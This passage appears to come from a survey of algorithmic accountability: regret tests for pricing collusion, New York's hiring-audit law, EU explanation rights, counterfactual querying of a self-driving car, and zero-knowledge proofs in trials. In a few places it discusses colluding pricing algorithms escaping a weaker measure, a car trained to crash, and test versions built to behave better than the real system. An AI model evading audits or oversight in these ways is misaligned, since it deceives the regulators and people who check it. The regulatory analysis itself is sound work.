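R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of days, c is the cost of a unit, pₜ is the price on day t, and xₜ(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold that day at price p. The rule σ replaces each price with another or leaves it alone. The formula finds the rule that would have raised profit the most.

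Suppose a unit costs 6. On half the days the seller charges 10 and sells 40 units, for a profit of 160. At 9, the best price on those days, it would have sold 60 units and made 180, so its regret on each of those days is 20. On the other days it charges 12, which is the best price. The best rule therefore changes 10 to 9 and keeps 12, and the seller's average regret for not following it is 10 per day.

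The rule has to treat all days with the same price alike. If the seller had charged 10 on the other days too, a change to 9 would also have applied to them, and losses there could have cancelled the gain. Offsetting the gain in this way is fair to a seller that could not tell the two kinds of day apart. But a seller that charges different prices has shown that it can, so the formula counts the gain on one kind of day without subtracting losses on the other.

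A weaker measure compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller can escape it. In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and competition would lead them to charge about 0.50 and 0.55. Instead, both charge 0.66, but one can recognize buyers who would pay little for either product and charges those buyers 0.30. No single price would have earned that seller more, so it has no regret by the weaker measure. Its calibrated regret is positive, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66.

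#### What the regulator needs

Nobody can observe what would have sold at a price the seller did not charge, so the method requires the algorithm to choose its prices partly at random. For each round, the seller logs the probability of every price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold. If it charges 9 in one round out of ten and sells 60 units each time, the regulator counts 600 units for each of those rounds and zero for the rest, which averages to 60 per round. Besides the logs, the regulator needs only a plausible range for the seller's cost, not the source code or the competitors' prices.

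It does need a great deal of data. A sufficient number of rounds is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/ε)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, ε is the margin of error, π is the smallest probability of any price, and 1 − α is the confidence level. With ten prices that each have at least a 1% chance, a margin of 5% of the highest price and 95% confidence, T comes to about 6.8 billion. This is a worst-case guarantee and less data might do in practice, but a corner shop is never going to produce enough.

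#### What passing proves

A seller passes if its estimated regret plus the margin of error is at most twice the regulator's target. Passing shows, with high confidence, that the seller priced close to its best interest for at least one cost in the plausible range, but it does not prove that this was the seller's real cost. In the example, a seller with a cost of 7 would make 120 at a price of either 10 or 9, so the regret on those days would disappear. If the regulator cannot rule out a cost of 7, and that cost also fits the days at 12, the seller passes.

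Failing the test doesn't prove collusion either, since a seller may have a bad algorithm or may not have varied its prices enough. Hartline and colleagues reply that good algorithms are available and that a seller can adapt one to pass at little cost. They would make passing a condition of using a pricing algorithm, so that nobody would have to prove an agreement.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, remove the requirement that a seller charge every price with some probability, since a shop may have good reasons to charge 2.99 and never 3.00. Where data are missing, the regulator now assumes the highest regret that fits the data. Suppose the seller in the example never tries 9, but sometimes tries 8 on the same kind of day and sells 70 units. Sales at 9 cannot be higher than at 8, so the regulator assumes 70. The regret for the day is then 50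 instead of 20. Missing data can no longer help a colluding seller, though an honest seller can still fail because of this assumption.

They also strengthen the case against the weaker measure. Even when neither seller has private information, one seller can lead a rival that uses a common kind of learning algorithm into high prices that benefit both, and neither shows regret against the best single price. The problem of false costs remains. In their simulations, the test detected colluding algorithms when the regulator knew the cost fairly precisely, but missed them when the regulator's range of possible costs extended far above the true cost. They conclude that a regulator would sometimes have to investigate what costs are reasonable in the market, which makes the test less automatic than the 2024 paper suggested.

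### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, has legal backing but uses much weaker measures. Employers that use software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor reports impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined. For software that scores applicants, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, groups could score above the median at equal rates but be interviewed at very different rates.

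The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit does not examine business necessity or alternatives, so the audit covers at most the first step of a disparate impact case. It also leaves out age and disability, two of the three grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each one. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough for the law to apply, and outsiders cannot check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

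Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. That could mean the software is mostly fair, but employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. Several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024), a study by Groves and colleagues, said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

For *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 FAccT paper, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, because an audit contains many ratios and one below 0.8 is enough to count it in the 53%.

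The data behind the audits were often poor. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but an employer may rely on records pooled from several companies, which may include few or none of its own. Another 16% used "test data", which in one case meant scores from a random number generator, so that test could not show anything about the software.

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. In the hiring example, the program selected 28 of 100 women and 40% of the men, for a ratio of 0.70. Suppose another 20 applicants had not stated their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 28/120 to 48/120, and the ratio from 0.58 to 1.0. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been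 below 0.8. This method makes the extreme assumption that all applicants with missing data belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports. The city had received two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to its complaint line, staff routed three correctly. The city agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, which included more proactive checks.

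A system that relies on complaints was always likely to struggle because applicants often don't know that software has screened them, according to the comptroller's notice, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

### Objections to mandatory audits

Some critics think a weak audit is worse than none, because companies can use it to advertise software that nobody has properly tested. In New York, for example, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gives out passes, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. They respond with ten recommendations for better laws, including a public archive of all audits, a standard format and coverage of more groups. Their study also partly answers the objection, since they could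 not have found the low ratios without the law.

Better reporting would not change the incentive to withhold audit results. An employer that posts a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, while the penalty for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered employers a safe harbor, or protection from liability for what they disclose. A safe harbor would probably lead employers to publish more audits, but it would also weaken the lawsuits that give them a reason to fix their software. No longer letting employers decide whether the law applies to them looks like the more direct remedy.

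Auditors may also lack independence or access. The employer chooses and pays them, and usually neither the employer nor the auditor can inspect the vendor's model. Cen and Alur observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that New York City's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A law could place the duty on vendors instead, but the city regulates employers within its borders, and many vendors are elsewhere.

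Companies worry that audits could expose trade secrets. The regret test shows that auditors can work from logs of decisions without reading the source code. A similar log of a hiring program's scores, cut-offs and selections would show more than a ratio at the median does, but it still wouldn't show who could have done the job.

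## What must be explained or disclosed, and to whom

An audit describes how a system treats groups, so it does little to explain to an applicant why a bank refused her a loan. She needs reasons she can understand. An investigator who suspects wrongdoing needs to query the system in detail, a court needs proof that both sides can check, and the public needs to know when a picture was partly made by a machine. A disclosure that satisfies one audience often fails another. Most applicants could not understand the bank's source code, and an investigator could not tell from a refusal letter alone whether the reasons in it are true.

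### Reasons for the person affected

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the company must disclose on request that it makes such decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain their significance and likely consequences for the person.

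The word "solely" could have let many lenders avoid the rule, because a bank can have an employee approve whatever a credit agency's score suggests. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in 2023 by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated the customer's credit too low. The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed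 the outcome may be enough.

Suppose the agency replies that two more years at the same address would have been enough. The customer can understand this and check whether the agency has the right address history. But the agency chose which change to report, and the customer cannot tell whether changing another input, perhaps a more embarrassing one, would also have changed the result.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests case by case. The Court rejected any national rule that automatically excludes access to trade secrets. Companies therefore cannot decide for themselves what to withhold, but nobody can know in advance how much a customer will see.

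Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR does not. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, even if a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, is subject to exceptions in other EU or national law, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR rights still apply, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

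Article 86 places the duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system. An employer that bought its software may not know how the software ranks people. The article does not specify how detailed the "main elements" must be, and it has no trade-secret rule of its own.

US credit law has a similar weakness. Lenders must name specific factors behind a refusal, such as a high debt-to-income ratio. But Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that applicants cannot check the calculation or test whether correcting a disputed debt would change the decision.

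### Answers for an investigator

An investigator with access to the program can test such changes directly. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023; CSLAW 2024) presents a tool for asking counterfactual queries, which are questions about what a system would have decided had the facts been different.

In their example, a self-driving car reaches an intersection without the right of way. It detects that another car is signaling a right turn and moves forward, but the other car goes straight and they collide. The self-driving car is at fault, but the law usually punishes deliberate harm more severely than a mistake, so the investigator also wants to know why the car moved. It may have relied on the signal, as a reasonable driver might. It may have been indifferent to the risk. Or someone may have designed it to cause crashes when the opportunity arose, perhaps to defraud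 insurers.

A written explanation would not settle the matter. For both the reasonable car and the crash-seeking one, it could read that going straight would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. The tool works as follows:

1. The investigator takes the facts at the critical moment from the car's logs, such as the other car's position and turn signal.
2. The investigator relaxes some of these facts, for instance by allowing any turn signal, and rules out the combination that actually occurred.
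3. The tool runs the program with symbols in place of fixed values and records which conditions lead to which decision. This technique, symbolic execution, turns the relevant part of the program into a formula.
4. A solver, which is software that finds values to satisfy a formula or proves that none exist, answers the query.
5. The investigator uses the answer to choose the next query.

A very simple car might move if the other car signals right and otherwise stay put. Its formula would be

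(signal = right and move = yes) or (signal ≠ right and move = no).

If the investigator asks whether the car would have moved whatever the signal, the solver answers no and offers a counterexample, such as a left signal. In general, a "would" query asks whether

(φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β

holds for all values. Here φ describes the scenarios, F the actual facts, Π the program's logic and β the behavior in question. A "might" query needs only one scenario that leads to the behavior.

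Judson and colleagues trained three cars in a simulated town, using the same code but different rewards. They penalized the standard car heavily for crashing and rewarded it for speed, rewarded the impatient car only for speed, and rewarded the pathological car mostly for crashing. The table shows two of the queries.

| Car | Would it always move, whatever the other car's signal? | Would it always move if the other car's position varied too? |
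|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No |
| Impatient | Yes | Yes |
| Pathological | Yes | No |

Together the answers distinguish all three cars, but they do not prove a motive. The last "no" means that the pathological car would stay put in at least one scenario, not that it would do so to lure another car into its path. The investigator has to infer the purpose from a series of answers, much as a jury infers a human driver's. Judson and colleagues leave it to policy to decide how a car's apparent purpose should affect its maker's liability.

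The tool analyzes the whole program, so it can also find mistakes outside the learned model. In a second test, a program computed body mass index from pounds and inches although its code expected kilograms and meters. For someone who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall, the program gets about 0.05 instead of 36, so even a sound model rates the person as low risk. The investigators asked whether any weight would have produced a high-risk rating, and the solver found one. If the model's cut-off were 30, that weight would have to be about 147,000 pounds, which would reveal the error.

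This assumes that the investigator has the real logs and the code that actually ran. A manufacturer could supply cleaned-up versions, as carmakers have used "defeat devices" to cheat emissions tests. The company also has to keep the exact model it used, since retraining can produce a different one. The program must be deterministic. The tool covers only what the car would have decided, not how other drivers would have reacted.

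Size is the larger obstacle. Queries about the signal took about eight seconds. When the position could also vary between 1.0 and 1.5, the number of paths through the code rose from three to 19, and queries took between two and five minutes. These were small models in a toy environment. Many modern systems rely on deep neural networks, which Judson and colleagues leave to future work, though they suggest adding specialized network verifiers. For now, an investigator would have to test a large learned model on individual cases, which can find a counterexample but can't prove that there is none.

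### A proposed right to query

Stewart would give the person affected a right to test such cases without filing a lawsuit. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, they could ask for access to a test version of the system, submit up to 50 altered versions of their application and see the resulting scores. The company would have to use the model that made the original decision but would not have to reveal its code.

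In one example, a 58-year-old woman scores 0.42 on a hiring screen with a threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and changing her name raises it to 0.58. Only the first change puts her above the threshold, so it gives her grounds for an appeal, and the employer must justify the difference. A change that does not reverse the result could also give her grounds if it moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points.

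To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among resolved cases, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those without access won 1 of 11. The quality of the company's explanation made little difference. The four people who received detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

He warns that the gap "almost certainly reflects selection effects". Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, companies settle when the evidence looks bad, and a strong claim may persuade a judge to grant access. He therefore uses the figures to diagnose where challenges fail, not as evidence that access causes success.

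The data have other problems. Regulators' cases entered the sample if they ended in a consent decree, a formal finding or a settlement above $50,000, and most of these outcomes also count as success. In borderline cases, the coder counted plaintiffs as having access if they could make specific, testable claims, which is close to measuring the strength of the case. One person did all the coding, and the tables give both 11 and 13 as the number of resolved cases without access.

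Stewart says six claims against online platforms failed despite full access because Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what users post. But the Supreme Court decided one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on anti-terrorism law. The case for expecting better outcomes depends on these numbers, although the argument that applicants deserve a fair chance to challenge a decision doesn't.

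A right to query would also miss some discrimination. The hiring program that penalizes career gaps has no information about sex, so a woman who changed her first name would see no effect. Her score would rise if she shortened the gap, but she would need data about other applicants to show that the penalty falls mainly on women. Stewart accepts that individual queries cannot replace audits of whole systems. Companies might also make the test version behave better than the real one, so he proposes unannounced checks by regulators.

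### Proof for a court

In a criminal trial, the operator may be the police, and they may want to hide the software even from the defense. *Law Enforcement Privilege* (Wexler, 2025) describes the US doctrine that allows this. Courts first decide whether the privilege applies to an investigative method, then balance secrecy against disclosure. More than 1,100 federal opinions have cited the privilege in the past forty years. For over a decade, police across the country concealed their use of Stingrays, devices that trick nearby phones into revealing information. Some prosecutors dropped cases when judges ordered them to disclose how the devices worked.

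Similar disputes have arisen over software that looks for child abuse images on file-sharing networks. A document from the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona describes how one such program, Torrential Downpour, contacts a computer's internet address and requests particular files. ProPublica's *Prosecutors dropping child porn charges after software tools are questioned* reports that judges were taking such challenges more seriously, though two defendants whose charges prosecutors had dropped still faced new trials. Developers and police say the software is essential for protecting children.

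*Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, CSLAW 2022) proposes a cryptographic solution, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the standard illustration, a color-blind skeptic thinks that two balls, one red and one green, are identical. The skeptic hides the balls, either swaps them or does not, and shows them again. Someone who sees color can always tell whether the balls were swapped. Someone who is bluffing guesses right half the time, so the chance of guessing right in all 20 of 20 rounds is about one in a million. The skeptic becomes convinced that the balls differ but never learns which one is red.

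Cryptographers can do the same for statements about a computer program. The police could publish a digital fingerprint of their software before using it, which would reveal nothing about the code but would stop them from changing it later. If they then claimed that the program downloaded only files the defendant had offered to share, and could state this precisely enough, they could prove it for the fingerprinted program. A defense expert could check the proof without seeing the code.

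Bitan and colleagues based their design on real cases involving modified file-sharing software and built a working prototype. The police would add the proof mechanism to their software so that they could later answer a defense expert's challenges in full and the expert could verify their claims independently. Bitan and colleagues also consider how the mechanism's existence might affect cases in which the police did not use it, since a judge might reasonably ask why the police still need complete secrecy.

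A proof of this kind covers only the statement someone has written down. It can't establish whether the log fed into it is accurate, whether the police ran the fingerprinted program, who was at the defendant's computer, or whether the search needed a warrant. An expert who has never seen the code also may not know what to challenge. "You can't question a secret you haven't been told", as Wexler, a co-author of the CSLAW paper, puts it.

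Her 2025 article offers a simpler remedy for some cases. Judges would ask how carefully the police had protected the information before the dispute. If a court order could protect it at least as well, the judge would normally let the defense see it. Disclosure seems better when it is available, because an expert who reads the code can find problems that nobody thought to ask about. Zero-knowledge proofs would be most useful for software that the police have kept under tight control.

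Zero-knowledge proofs also have uses outside criminal law. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) applies them to loan applicants who must reveal personal information to show that they qualify, and to regulators whose tools people could evade if the details were public. Judson and colleagues note that their formulas for what a program actually did could also be used in such proofs.

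### Notices for the public

Article 50 of the AI Act uses labels to tell the public about synthetic content. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (Meding and Sorge, 2024), one of the model papers that Feigenbaum and Weitzner chose, examines which pictures need a label. The act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be ...".

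Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates synthetic content must mark its output in a machine-readable form. This duty does not apply to systems that assist with "standard editing" or that do not substantially alter the input data "or the semantics thereof". Under Article 50(4), a deployer who uses a system to make a deep fake must disclose that the content is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

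Google's "Best Take" feature shows how hard these terms are to apply. The phone takes several photos of a group and can replace one person's face with a better version from another shot, so that everyone is smiling with their eyes open. The scene never occurred, but most viewers would probably still call the photo authentic, because the smile was real and happened within seconds of the others. But the shots can be up to ten seconds apart, and in that time someone may have stopped smiling because the others were laughing at a joke at their expense. Meding and Sorge conclude that such a photo may well be a deep fake.

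Whether Best Take counts as standard editing is also unclear. Phones have long combined several shots into panoramas without objection, but Best Take deliberately changes a facial expression, and Google markets it as a special feature. Meding and Sorge therefore think it could produce deep fakes that fall outside the exception and that Google would have to mark. The family that took the photo would not have to disclose anything, because the definition of a deployer in Osborne Clarke's text excludes personal, non-professional use. That exclusion would not cover a company that used the photo in an advertisement.

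The second exception worries them more. They altered a photo of a hand in two ways, adding a pistol in one version and slightly changing the brightness around the hand in the other. The average change per pixel was the same in both. If a provider can escape the duty by showing that *either* the data or the meaning is substantially unchanged, the image with the pistol might go unmarked. They recommend deleting the words about input data.

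A court could avoid this result without new legislation. In ordinary English, a system that does not alter "the input data or the semantics" leaves both unchanged, and adding a pistol plainly changes the meaning.

Labels also do little for the people depicted, because a pornographic deep fake can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is fake. Meding and Sorge cite critics who object that the act focuses on viewers and neglects victims, such as those in these deep fakes.

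Under the original act, Articles 50 and 86 were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also proposed giving providers of generative systems already on the market more time to add the marks. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on July 8, 2026, amended the act, and the dates that bind companies are those in Articles 111 and 113 of the amended version.

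### Harms that no individual can see

Some harms fall outside all of these duties because the person affected doesn't know they have happened. A woman who never sees an advertisement for a job has no decision to contest and no content to label. *The Case for Establishing a Collective Perspective to Address the Harms of Platform Personalization* (Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett, 2022) argues that remedies built around individuals are inadequate here. Platforms personalize what each person sees using patterns in data about many others, so one person's data and feed reveal little about how the system works.

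One proposal would give a third party an ongoing view, with privacy safeguards, of what platforms know about a large, representative population and what content those people receive. The third party could then check, for example, whether women get fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs than equally qualified men. The Digital Services Act gives researchers some of this access, but only one project at a time.
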